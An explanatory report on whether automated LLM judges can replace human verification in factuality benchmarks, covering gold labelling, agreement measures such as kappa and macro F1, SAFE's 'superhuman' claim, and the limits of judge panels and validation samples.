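# Can automated judges replace manual verification in factuality benchmarks?

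## How a factuality benchmark gets its labels

A factuality benchmark measures how often a language model makes statements that are false or that its sources do not support. It has a set of questions, a procedure for checking the statements in the answers, and a rule for turning the results into a score. Checking by hand is slow and costly, so most benchmarks now use another language model as the judge and compare a sample of its verdicts with labels from people. Researchers disagree about how much of the checking a judge can take over, partly because the word "verification" covers several tasks.

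### One answer, from question to score

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) present JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese benchmark, in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. They sampled 85 questions from an older collection about misleading information on Japanese social media and put each one to two models drawn at random from a pool of eleven. One question was "Is it free to call an ambulance in Japan?" One model replied that there is normally a fee and gave the number to dial.

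An answer like this contains several statements, some of which may be right and others wrong, so a program splits it into claims that a reader can check separately. Niwa and colleagues used a small language model, Llama-3-8B, to break up sentences, replace pronouns with names, restore missing dates and causes, and rewrite anything too vague to check. According to *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), each claim in a good split is verifiable, follows from the original sentence without additions, and makes sense in isolation. The choice of claims affects the score, so two benchmarks can disagree about a model because they check different claims. SAFE, an automated pipeline that checks facts by web search, filters out claims it classes as irrelevant, and *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) relays the objection that this filter also discards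 many checkable ones.

To gather evidence, the researchers had a model write a search query for each claim and kept up to ten results from a list of 1,397 web domains chosen beforehand, including those of ministries, universities, newspapers and listed companies. They excluded two fact-checking sites whose articles might reveal the verdict. Three professional annotators then read the question, the full answer and the pages, and marked each claim Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo as of a stated date. The labels need a date because 46% of the questions have answers that can change. For the ambulance claim, the annotators cited a passage stating that users currently pay nothing, and marked the claim Refuted as of 15 February 2026.

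That final label is the gold label, the one a benchmark treats as correct when it scores a model or a judge. It is less certain than its name suggests. When the three annotators differed, Supported or Refuted took precedence over NotEnoughInfo, and a majority settled any conflict between Supported and Refuted. One annotator who found a passage could therefore override two who found none. This rule is sensible because failing to find a page proves little, but it also lets a single misreading become the gold label. Two further annotators relabelled 50 claims as a check, and all the label sets matched on factuality for 94% of them. However, these annotators were given the passage behind the original judgment, so the check tested how the passage was read but not the search for it. The whole exercise cost about 7.50 US dollars per claim.

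A gold label also depends on the criterion used to assign it. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) distinguish two criteria that benchmark builders often conflate. Under reference faithfulness, an answer fails if any claim in it goes beyond the reference answer. Under factual correctness, it fails only if a claim contradicts the reference or a specific detail is untrue. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "Paris, on the Seine". The added detail is true but absent from the reference, so the answer fails reference faithfulness and passes factual correctness.

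Finally, the labels become a score. The obvious choice is the share of claims that are supported, but that share depends on how the benchmark treats claims labelled NotEnoughInfo. JSFactCheckBench has 929 Supported claims, 250 Refuted and 559 NotEnoughInfo, besides some that nobody could evaluate. The score is 79% if it ignores NotEnoughInfo claims and 53% if it counts them as failures. Both figures weight every claim equally, although only a quarter of the claims answer the question directly, so an error about the ambulance fee counts the same as an error in an aside. A plain share also rewards a model for repeating one correct fact, so *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) uses F1@K, which also accounts for coverage. The grounding test in the FACTS suite, which Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) describe in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, is stricter and fails the whole response if one claim is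 unsupported.

### Where people do the work

People may do the work at four points in this chain, and "replacing manual verification" means something different at each.

People may write the questions and the reference answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how this was done for SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions. One person wrote each question and its answer, a second person answered it without seeing the first answer, and the researchers kept the question only if the two answers agreed. A third person then answered 1,000 of the questions. The researchers estimated from the mismatches that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty, mostly because questions are ambiguous, sources contradict each other, or a question has more than one right answer. If a model writes the questions and reference answers instead,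 its mistakes become part of the standard used to grade other models.

People may also choose the evidence. Niwa and colleagues decided which domains were admissible, and their annotators picked the deciding passages from 667 of 10,011 candidate pages. If this step is automated, a search engine and a model select the evidence instead. That selection can affect the verdicts. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) cites earlier work in which verdicts depended on the source the evaluator received.

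By replacing manual verification, most writers mean automating the labelling of claims. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents UniFact, a framework in which a judge labels every answer. The judge receives the reference answer and the relevant evidence from existing datasets, so it takes over the labelling but none of the earlier steps.

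The last step is to check the judge by comparing its grades with human labels on a validation sample. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the automatic grader on two, though they note that they did not study this formally. Some researchers want to automate this step too. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys "meta-judges", models that evaluate other models' verdicts, and lists shared biases among the unsolved problems. Removing people from this step is a bigger change than removing them from labelling, because it leaves no outside check on mistakes the models share.

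### Measuring a judge against people

Suppose people have labelled 100 claims, and a judge then labels the same 100. The numbers below are invented.

| | Judge: unsupported | Judge: supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gold: unsupported** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **Gold: supported** | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| **Total** | 16 | 84 | 100 |

*Agreement* is the share of claims on which the two labels match: (12 + 76) / 100 = 0.88.

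Some of those matches would occur by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this, and *MISHAP-Bench* (2026) gives its formula for two labels as kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). The gold labels call 20% of claims unsupported and the judge calls 16% unsupported, so by chance they would agree on "unsupported" for 0.20 × 0.16 = 0.032 of the claims and on "supported" for 0.80 × 0.84 = 0.672. Expected agreement is the sum, 0.704, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704) = 0.59. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. For comparison, the two human annotators in Valjakka and colleagues' study reached 0.808 on 300 answers.

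*Sensitivity* is the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags, 12 / 20 = 0.60. *Specificity* is the share of supported claims that it passes, 76 / 80 = 0.95. Their mean, 0.775, is called *balanced accuracy*.

*Macro F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so the rare label counts as much as the common one. For the unsupported label, the judge is right on 12 of the 16 claims it flags (precision 0.75) and finds 12 of the 20 unsupported claims (recall 0.60). F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67. For the supported label, precision is 76 / 84 = 0.90 and recall is 0.95, which gives an F1 of 0.93. The average of 0.67 and 0.93 is a macro F1 of 0.80.

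The same judge therefore scores 0.88 or 0.60, depending on the measure, and which measure matters depends on the use. For scoring the answering model, the judge's error is only four points (84% of claims supported, against 80% in the gold labels), because its eight misses and four false alarms partly cancel. It is poor at finding false claims, since it misses two in five. Agreement also rises when nearly all claims are supported, even if the judge is no better. That is why *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) treats its human check of a judge as limited, even though two of its three annotators endorsed over 99% of the judge's verdicts.

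The choice of measure can change which judge looks best. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark on long documents, GPT-5.4 scores slightly higher than GPT-5.5 on accuracy against human labels (0.908 vs. 0.907) but lower on kappa (0.768 vs. 0.791) and macro F1 (0.884 vs. 0.895).

### Three tasks, in order of difficulty

Judges do three rather different tasks under the one name, and a good result on one of them says little about the next.

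The easiest grading task is comparing a short answer with a reference answer. One SimpleQA question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. A grader only has to check whether the answer contains that name and nothing that contradicts it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen judges on this kind of task, and nearly all the accuracies in their tables were above 90% with the original references. But a judge's own knowledge can interfere with its grading. When the researchers told the judges to grade by a wrong reference, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% on a set of science questions, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

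Checking whether a supplied document supports a claim, regardless of whether the document is right, is called grounded factuality. It is harder because the judge has to find the relevant lines, draw the inference that the claim needs, and notice when the text supports only part of it. The standard test, LLM-AggreFact, pools 29,320 such claims from eleven datasets. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report a balanced accuracy of 79.51% for a system from their own company, level with the best published result. That is only about two percentage points above the 77.5% of the invented judge in the table.

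In open-world factuality, the judge must decide whether a claim is true using any evidence it can find. It must also search for that evidence, decide which sources to trust and as of what date, and know when to stop looking. A claim can match its cited source and still be wrong because the source is outdated or disputed, as Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact*. They asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from long research reports in their own fields and, without telling them which, included some claims whose correct labels were already known. Working without help, the specialists labeled 60.8% of these known claims correctly. When claims are this hard to check, a judge that disagrees with the human label may well be right.

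Those figures come from different datasets and different measures, so they cannot by themselves establish the order of difficulty. Two studies offer a closer comparison. In one, Niwa and colleagues gave six models the same claims with varying evidence and measured macro F1 over the three labels. GPT-5.1 scored 0.770 with the deciding passage, 0.701 with a long stretch of the page around it, 0.700 with excerpts from up to ten pages, and 0.549 with no evidence. LLM-jp-4, a smaller open model, scored 0.752, 0.670, 0.624 and 0.485 under the same conditions. Both models did worse when they had to find the passage in a longer text. Moving from one page to excerpts from several lowered LLM-jp-4's score further but barely changed GPT-5.1's. The test probably overstates how well GPT-5.1 handles multiple sources, since the researchers had done the search in advance and made sure that the deciding passage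 was among the excerpts.

In a similar comparison by Su and colleagues, four students checked 1,602 answers labelled by a judge that had both the reference answer and the evidence. They agreed with 97.42% of its "hallucination" labels and 99.02% of its "non-hallucination" labels. Checkers that had to fetch their own passages from Wikipedia did far worse at predicting those labels. Their AUC, the probability that a checker ranks a false answer as more suspect than a correct one, ran from 0.49 (no better than chance) to 0.83. These checkers used a simple keyword search, so better search would narrow the gap, but it is unclear by how much.

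The disagreement is over who should make the final decision on a gold label. One position is that judges can replace manual verification because, with good references or good search, they label claims about as well as people do and at a scale people cannot match. Another is that human annotation must remain the reference, because a judge's accuracy is unknown until someone measures it against labels that no model produced. Huang and colleagues defend a third position, that the reference should be a label open to audit and revision, so that a person or model with better evidence can overturn it.

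## The case for replacing manual verification with automated judges

The argument for handing the labelling to a judge goes like this:

1. People cannot check claims fast enough to keep up with new models and long answers.
2. Judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other.
3. When a judge and a person disagree, the judge is often right.
4. A judge can therefore label claims at scale, with people checking only a small sample.

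An automated judge that is as accurate as people is a cheap substitute for them. The stronger argument, that judges are right more often than people, goes back to a 2024 paper on SAFE, the pipeline that checks facts by web search. If that is true, judges would improve on manual verification, and human labels would be a poor standard for evaluating them. Later studies have tested judges on harder claims and against better-qualified people.

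### The cost of labelling each new model

A factuality label applies to one answer from one model, so someone has to label the answers of every new model. Su and colleagues argue that a stored set of labelled outputs soon covers only old models. They tested MIND, a method that predicts errors from the answering model's internal representations. On the PopQA question set, its AUC was 0.80 for answers from Llama-3.1-8B but 0.56 for answers from Qwen2.5-14B. Testing it on the Llama answers alone would have greatly overstated how well it works.

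The time manual labelling takes depends on the claims. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) labels claims from short answers in English, French, Spanish and German. Its human annotators labelled roughly 350 claims an hour, so the full set of about 34,000 would have taken them around 100 hours. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each labelled the full set, for about 50 US dollars in total. These claims are easy to check because many are only a few words long, as a program starts a new one at almost every punctuation mark or common function word, and because each question comes with a Wikipedia page that contains the answer. A team could also manage 100 hours of labelling if it had to do it only once, but every added language or model requires more.

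Specialist claims take far longer to check. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) has models answer questions on law, medicine, research and coding over several turns, citing sources as they go. Two postgraduates spent around ten hours checking just over 120 claims from ten of the research answers, because they had to understand the academic papers before judging what a model had said about them. At an hour per answer, checking one answer from each of the benchmark's 750 non-coding conversations would take 750 hours, and the work would have to be repeated for each new model.

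Automated judges can label answers much faster than people can. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet labelled 300,000 short answers in about an hour for roughly 176 dollars. Even at 350 answers an hour, one person would need more than 850 hours. However, the judge received only the question and the answer, so it had to rely on information learned in training. The low cost supports using judges only if their labels are accurate.

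### SAFE and the word "superhuman"

*Long-form factuality in large language models*, a paper from Google DeepMind, introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) and LongFact, a set of 2,280 questions that call for long answers. In SAFE, a language model splits an answer into self-contained facts and discards the irrelevant ones. For each remaining fact, it writes a Google query, reads the results, and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the fact. SAFE measures what this report calls open-world factuality.

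The researchers tested SAFE on about 16,000 facts that people had already labelled for an earlier dataset. VentureBeat reports that SAFE agreed with the human annotators on 72% of them. The researchers also examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76. The Decoder adds that the annotators were right in 19, which leaves five where neither was right. The Decoder also reports that checking an answer costs $0.19 with SAFE and $4 with human annotators, more than 20 times as much.

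An agreement rate of 72% is weak support by itself, so the case depends on the disagreements. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76 and the annotators in 19. If both were right whenever they agreed, SAFE would be right on about 72% + (0.76 × 28%) = 93% of the facts, and the annotators on about 72% + (0.19 × 28%) = 77%. Sampling error does not explain SAFE's lead, since the 95% interval around 76 out of 100 runs from about 67% to 83%. The assumption that both were right whenever they agreed is harder to defend, because checking only the disagreements cannot reveal errors they shared.

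The paper concluded that language-model agents can achieve "superhuman rating performance". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who often criticizes inflated claims, replied that "superhuman" might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". He said that a comparison with a true human fact-checker would be different, and likened the claim to calling 1985 chess software superhuman. VentureBeat agreed with him and asked for details of the annotators' qualifications, pay and procedure.

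Marcus is right about the word, but one can reply that benchmark builders rarely have access to professional fact-checkers. If the realistic alternative is a crowd worker, a judge that beats crowd workers improves the benchmark, however well an expert would have done. This reply works for general knowledge but is weak for benchmarks on law or medicine, where a careful builder would hire specialists.

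Another reply is that SAFE was an early system. According to The Decoder, it ran on GPT-3.5, and most of its failures came from faulty reasoning, which newer models should reduce. But better reasoning will not fix every failure. Fan and colleagues point out that SAFE's search tool returns only short snippets of each page. If the sentence that settles a claim is in a table, a footnote or the middle of a PDF, SAFE never retrieves it. SAFE also does poorly on the specialist claims in Huang and colleagues' deep research reports. So the objection still applies to SAFE on hard claims, and the remaining question is whether later judges can match qualified people.

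### Judges against qualified people

For every claim, Fan and colleagues check whether the cited source exists, with the right details, and whether it contains what the model attributes to it. For example, one model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The reference is sound because the SimpleQA paper exists, but the content is wrong because the benchmark's questions were meant to have answers that do not change over time. Only someone who has read the paper would notice this error.

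Their judge can fetch whole web pages and PDFs, and it keeps searching until a model rates the evidence as sufficient. It matched the two postgraduates' agreed labels on content for 87.9% of claims, compared with 81.8% for SAFE, while the postgraduates matched each other on 92.5%. The judge's shortfall against the postgraduates is only five or six claims out of about 120. Its agreement on whether the source exists was 97.0%, above the postgraduates' 93.5%. This is good evidence that better search closes much of the gap in open-world factuality, though it comes from one field and ten answers.

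Judges tend to do better when they are given the evidence. *VeriFact* (2025) describes a system that checks clinical text against a patient's health records, a test of grounded factuality. For summaries written by a language model, the system matched the clinicians' ground-truth labels on 88.8% of claims, while individual clinicians picked at random agreed with each other on 88.5%. For whole sentences, the figures were 92.7% and 84.7%. This is the most direct answer to Marcus, because it compares the system with clinicians. The comparison still favours the system somewhat. The percentages belong to its best configurations, and the system is good at recognising supported statements, which make up most of such summaries because the model wrote them from the same records.

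Dentan and colleagues also report that their labels agree with people nearly as well as people agree with each other, but only after filtering. They kept an answer only if GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed on every claim in it, which left 61% of the claims. Two annotators then labelled about 865 of these. Kappa was 0.82 and 0.85 between the models' labels and each annotator, and 0.92 between the annotators. On 511 claims drawn before filtering, kappa between the annotators was only 0.80, so the filter had removed claims that people, as well as the models, found hard. The 50 dollars therefore paid for dependable labels on the easier three-fifths of the claims, and the rest went unlabelled. Each model worked from a few passages of the relevant Wikipedia page, so this task too is closest to grounded factuality.

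The easiest task, comparing an answer with a reference answer, gives similar results in medicine. In *ClinHallu*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had two evaluators with medical backgrounds label a tenth of their 7,031 questions about medical images. The judge agreed with the evaluators on 94.0% of answers, and the evaluators agreed with each other on 96.2%. *FACTUM* (2026), which tests whether documents support a model's citations, compared 100 judgments and found a kappa of 0.68 between the judge and the assessors and 0.71 between the two assessors.

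| Study | Task | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Answer against reference answer | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| *VeriFact* | Grounded: claims against patient records | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Dentan and colleagues | Grounded: claims against Wikipedia, filtered | kappa 0.82 and 0.85 | kappa 0.92 |
| *FACTUM* | Grounded: citations against documents | kappa 0.68 | kappa 0.71 |
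| Fan and colleagues | Open-world: does the source exist? | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| Fan and colleagues | Open-world: does it support the content? | 87.9% | 92.5% |

The table shows that judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, but a small gap in agreement can mean a large relative difference in error rates. For the medical images, suppose each evaluator labels an answer correctly with probability *a*, and that mistakes are independent. Two evaluators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so *a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.962, which gives *a* = 0.981. A judge with accuracy *j* agrees with an evaluator with probability *ja* + (1 − *j*)(1 − *a*). Setting this to 0.940 gives *j* = 0.958. On these assumptions, the judge makes about 4 mistakes per 100 answers and a trained evaluator about 2. But if the evaluators tend to misread the same images, they are less accurate than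 their agreement suggests, and the judge may be as accurate as they are.

A judge can also fall clearly short of human annotators. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), two annotators and a judge labelled 741 facts to assess meeting summaries. The judge was as consistent as a person in deciding whether a summary was complete. It did worse in deciding whether a summary was faithful to the meeting, a grounded task, where its kappa with the two annotators was 0.62 and 0.57, below their agreement with each other. When the annotators agreed with each other but not with the judge, the judge was too lenient in 32 of 34 cases.

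Other judges are too strict. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini matched human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 short answers to questions from TruthfulQA, an older benchmark of common misconceptions. It accepted fewer than 1% of the wrong answers but rejected 8.5% of the right ones, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. With that judge, a model that never made a mistake would score 91.5%. A judge that usually agrees with humans can therefore still produce an inaccurate score if its errors all run in one direction.

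### Planted errors

All these comparisons use human labels as the standard, so a judge can never score higher than the people who set it. To find out whether a judge is better than a person, researchers need claims whose truth they know from some other source. To get such claims, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini write two long answers to each LongFact prompt, then introduced factual errors by hand into one of them. Human and machine annotators had to pick the better answer.

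Three non-expert annotators looked at every pair. They called 18% of the pairs a tie and chose the right answer in 76.83% of the rest. If each tie counts as a coin flip, their accuracy drops to about 72%. An automated judge that used a search tool based on SAFE chose correctly in about 80 to 81% of cases, higher than either human figure.

This supports the claim that a judge can outperform the people who usually do the work. It is less clear that search is the reason. A plain GPT-4o judge with a short prompt scored 63%, and adding the search tool raised that to 81%. But with a longer prompt that told it to write its own answer first, the same model scored 78% without search, and the tool then added only two points. Findeis and colleagues stress how sensitive the results are to the prompt.

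The study is also narrower than SAFE's. It covers open-world factuality on long answers, but the judge has to pick the better of two answers, which it can do without labelling every claim correctly. Planted errors may also differ from the ones models make by themselves. Marcus's objection applies here too, since the annotators were not experts.

Experts also make mistakes. The specialists in Huang and colleagues' study scored poorly on known claims. This weakens the assumption behind Marcus's objection, that an expert label would settle the matter, but it does not show that a judge would have done better.

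### Benchmarks that label themselves

If judges are good enough, a benchmark no longer needs a fixed set of labelled answers. In UniFact, a framework from Su and colleagues, researchers can plug in any model to answer questions from five existing datasets, and Qwen-2.5-32B labels the answers. Researchers can get labels for a new model as soon as it is available. They can also record the model's internal signals while it writes, which is impossible with answers that someone else collected.

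The check by four students shows that replacing manual verification with an automated judge loses little accuracy. They rejected the judge's label for about 23 of the 890 answers it had marked as hallucinations and about 7 of the 712 it had marked as correct. If the students were right every time, correcting these labels would lower the share of false answers from 55.6% to 54.6%, a difference that rarely matters for ranking models. The students were more likely to agree with the judge than if they had labelled the answers without seeing its labels, but even several times as many errors would leave the labels usable.

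This success was on the easiest of the three tasks. The judge has both the reference answer and the evidence, and without them it can reject a correct answer. In an example from Su and colleagues, a model correctly answered that Taylor Momsen played Cindy Lou Who in the 2000 film of *How the Grinch Stole Christmas*. A checker that had to find its own evidence retrieved nothing about her and called the answer a hallucination. When given the right passage, it called the same answer factual.

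Lin, Deng and colleagues (2025) go further in *FACT-AUDIT* and automate the writing of the test items, which measure how well language models check facts. They object to hand-made datasets because these are expensive to extend, their items may leak into training data, and most score only a model's verdict and ignore its stated reasons.

FACT-AUDIT divides the work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions. One agent lists kinds of claims to test, such as rumours or claims that need several steps of reasoning. Another writes the items, some with evidence attached. An inspector rejects weak items and checks evidence against Wikipedia. The tested model then gives a verdict and a justification, and an evaluator grades the response from 1 to 10, where a score of 3 or less is a failure. Another agent studies the failures and writes similar items, and the first agent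 adds kinds of claims on which the model did badly.

Grading the justification catches errors that grading only the verdict would miss. GPT-4o gave the right verdict on the claim that bamboo can grow 35 inches in a day, but wrote in its justification that 35 inches is 91 centimetres, when it is 88.9.

The idea behind the search for failures is importance sampling. Let *p(x)* be the distribution of claims in the world and *F(x)* a measure of how badly the tested model does on claim *x*. The goal is the average of *F* over *p*. Most claims drawn from *p* would be ones the model handles easily, so the agents draw from another distribution, *q*, that favours hard ones. In theory, a weight corrects for this choice:

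E_p[F(x)] = E_q[F(x) · p(x)/q(x)]

In practice nobody can compute *p* or *q*. Lin and colleagues drop the weights and describe the result as an upper bound on the model's weakness. GPT-4o's failure rate of 12.02% therefore describes the items the agents chose for it, not how often it fails on claims in general. Since the agents build on each model's mistakes, the models in the ranking also answered partly different questions.

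To test whether writing items automatically distorts the results, Lin and colleagues replaced the agents' starting items with human-written ones from an existing dataset. The failure rates of three models changed by less than 0.7 percentage points. This is encouraging about the items but doesn't test the grading, because the same evaluator marked both versions. They also ran human studies of quality, and they concede that some bias in the agents is unavoidable and that the agents cannot easily take in new information. GPT-4o failed 10.61% of the items that supply evidence and 23.05% of those that make the model rely on memory. FACT-AUDIT shows that a benchmark can run with hardly any human labour, but there is less evidence that its grades are right than there is for UniFact's.

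### The routine validation study

Most researchers who use a judge have two or three people label a validation sample, usually of 100 to 500 items, and let the judge label everything else. In *HALP* (2026), three experts labelled 200 answers about images. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was 0.89, and GPT-4 matched their consensus in 97% of cases. The researchers took this as confirmation that GPT-4 could label the whole evaluation. Some samples are smaller, such as the 50 items that *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026) uses to support a judge for a grounded task, checking whether a given context contains a fact.

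Checking a judge against a hand-labelled sample of the answers it will go on to label has an advantage over citing someone else's results, because nobody has to assume that the judge's accuracy carries over from another dataset. A careful check can also show what kind of error to watch for. For *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of code that calls nonexistent packages or functions, researchers labelled 138 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, then re-examined every disagreement. Agreement was 94%, with a kappa of 0.91. Most of the disputed responses used a real package but invented part of its interface. The researchers also used their own labels in place of the judge's for those 138 responses.

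But a validation study supports only the label it tests. When the same researchers compared labels for the kind of behaviour behind each hallucination, agreement fell to 67% of 42 responses, and they call those results indicative. Agreement also fell in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), a study of short answers. Human labels matched the judge's on all 200 examples when the choice was between a refusal and a hallucination, but on only 83.3% and 85.8% in two harder settings.

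A judge's measured agreement with humans can also depend on who labels the claims. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compares three judges with two annotators on whether sources support a search system's claims. GPT-5.2 agreed with one annotator on 94.1% of 101 claims and with the other on 82.4% of 102. The annotators labelled different samples, which may explain part of the gap. The researchers attribute some of it to the second annotator accepting borderline claims that GPT-5.2 counted as overstated.

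Researchers have no common threshold for deciding when a judge is reliable enough. *FACTUM* treats a kappa of 0.68 as confirmation that the judge is reliable, while *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* reports 0.62 as a shortfall. Both reasonably compare the judge with the level of agreement among human annotators, but in *FACTUM* that agreement was only 0.71. A judge can more easily appear as good as a person when the annotators are less consistent.

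## The case for keeping human annotation as the reference

Nearly all the agreement figures in favour of automated judges compare a judge's verdicts with human labels. Those who want human annotation to remain the reference build their argument on this dependence. They argue that a judge is a measuring instrument, and that nobody can tell how accurate it is from its readings alone, so someone has to check them against something outside the instrument. For the statements in an ordinary model answer, that means a label from a person who has looked at the evidence. A second judge cannot replace that label, because two judges can agree and both be wrong.

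Under this position, an automated judge may still label most of the claims, as long as people have measured how often it errs. If the judge and the human label disagree, the human label stands and the disagreement counts as the judge's error, which is where this position differs from the case for replacement.

### Calibrating a judge

*Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026), a paper on judges in biomedical research, notes that surveys already treat the judge as a measurement system that needs its own evaluation. It adds that a model's label can be useful without being "final human truth".

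In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) scored the same hallucination detectors against two sets of labels, one from people and one from a large commercial model acting as judge. They used TRIVIA+, a test of grounded factuality they built, in which three models answer questions from documents of up to 94,000 characters. A detector that gave a judge three examples of past mistakes had an F1 of 0.93 on the model's labels and 0.69 on the human ones. Another, which used an automatically improved version of the prompt, fell from 0.91 to 0.67. A small model that the researchers had trained for the task dropped less, from 0.71 to 0.66.

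The commercial model's labels matched the human labels on just 74.9% of answers. Detectors that worked much like the model were therefore marked correct when they repeated its mistakes, which raised their scores. Without human labels, the researchers would have seen only these higher scores.

An outside reference could also come from planted errors instead of human annotation. Findeis and colleagues, for example, planted errors in answers, so they knew the truth without asking an annotator. But planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. The trained detector in Chen and colleagues' study reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, a dataset whose false answers were written by a model instructed to produce them. On two datasets of natural errors, it scored 0.67 and 0.66. Part of the gap arises because F1 tends to rise with the share of false answers, which is half in HaluEval and about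 a third or less in the other two. That difference is too small to explain the whole drop, so success on planted errors doesn't show that a judge can find the errors models make on their own.

Human annotators also make mistakes, which distort the calibration. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that comparing a judge with an annotator measures agreement with that annotator, not accuracy. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 claims are unsupported and a judge labels every claim correctly. The annotator catches 90% of the unsupported claims and passes 95% of the supported ones, so she flags 180 unsupported claims and 40 supported ones. The judge flags only 180 of those 220 claims, so its sensitivity appears to be 0.82 instead of 1.

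If someone has measured the annotator's error rates, simple algebra can undo the damage. Let *u* be the share of all claims that are unsupported and flagged by the judge, and *v* the share that are supported and flagged by the judge. Then:

share flagged by both = 0.90*u* + 0.05*v* = 0.18

share flagged only by the judge = 0.10*u* + 0.95*v* = 0.02

The solution is *u* = 0.20 and *v* = 0. The annotator's flag rate of 22% implies that 20% of claims are unsupported, so the judge caught them all. The correction assumes that, for supported and unsupported claims alike, the judge and the annotator err independently. If both tend to miss the same subtle errors, the correction gives the wrong answer.

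Chen and colleagues reduced human error by collecting more labels. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. They therefore started with two labels per item and added more when those conflicted, up to six. Later they dropped the weakest annotators and collected three labels per item. If the annotators' mistakes had been independent, two who agreed would have been right at least 92% of the time (0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²)), so people share some errors as well. Experts' mistakes are harder to remove this way, and the view that labels should stay open to revision starts from those mistakes.

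### Adding more judges

Silva and colleagues conclude from their survey of meta-judges that compensating for a fallible judge by adding other judges, or by having a model review its verdicts, has limited value. They call meta-judges a complement to careful evaluation, not a replacement for it. Models share biases, and a meta-judge mostly checks whether a judgment is internally consistent, which a false judgment can be.

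The survey also reports gains in automated judging. One system scores judgments, discards those below a threshold, and improves precision by more than 15% on JudgeBench, a test of judges. The researchers could measure this improvement because JudgeBench has human annotations. Another method, Meta-Rewarding, trains a single model that answers questions, judges its own answers and then judges those judgments. It improved the model considerably, but the judge kept giving too many high scores, and the gains in agreement with human judgments shrank in later rounds. Researchers could not have detected that slowdown by comparing the model only with itself.

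*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how much independent information a panel provides. With *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of votes is:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 provide about as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. No vote among them could have recovered the right label for those items. The mistakes also leaned toward one label, with about half coming from calling something a contradiction when it was not.

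Agreement between two judges can be just as misleading. For *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial models, DeepSeek and Claude graded the same 3,000 responses and agreed on 91.6%. One of the researchers then labelled all 252 disagreements and 252 of the agreements, without seeing the judges' verdicts. Compared with the researcher's labels, DeepSeek tended to be too strict and Claude too lenient, which the agreement rate alone could not have shown.

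The sample of agreements also gives an estimate of the errors that both judges share. DeepSeek matched the researcher on 91.4% of verdicts overall, and on three in five of the verdicts where the judges disagreed. The judges disagreed on 8.4% of responses, so those matches account for about 5 points of the 91.4%, and the agreements account for the other 86.4. Since the judges agreed on 91.6% of responses, both differed from the researcher on about 5% of responses while agreeing with each other. Checking only the disagreements, as was done for SAFE, would have missed all of these errors.

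However, the same study shows that some conclusions can hold even when the judge is uncalibrated. Switching the judge from DeepSeek to Claude raised the scores by four to fifteen points, but every significant comparison between configurations kept its direction. A judge may therefore need less calibration for comparing two systems than for measuring how often a system is right.

Panels of LLM judges do not save much human work either. According to *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026), each additional judge uses some of the limited labels available for calibration and validation, because the weight to give its votes has to be learned.

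### The human work behind the FACTS suite

Models grade all the responses in Google's FACTS suite, but Cheng and colleagues describe human work in each of its four parts. The parts cover questions about images, questions to answer from memory, questions that need a search, and long answers about a supplied document.

For each of about 1,500 image questions, people wrote a list of facts and marked as essential those that a good answer must contain. A response counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing. One question shows a Mexican locomotive and asks what it is and when it was introduced. The essential facts are its identity and the year 1949. A model identified the locomotive but gave 1939 for the model line and 1945 for this engine. The judge found one of the two essential facts and marked the dates as contradictions.

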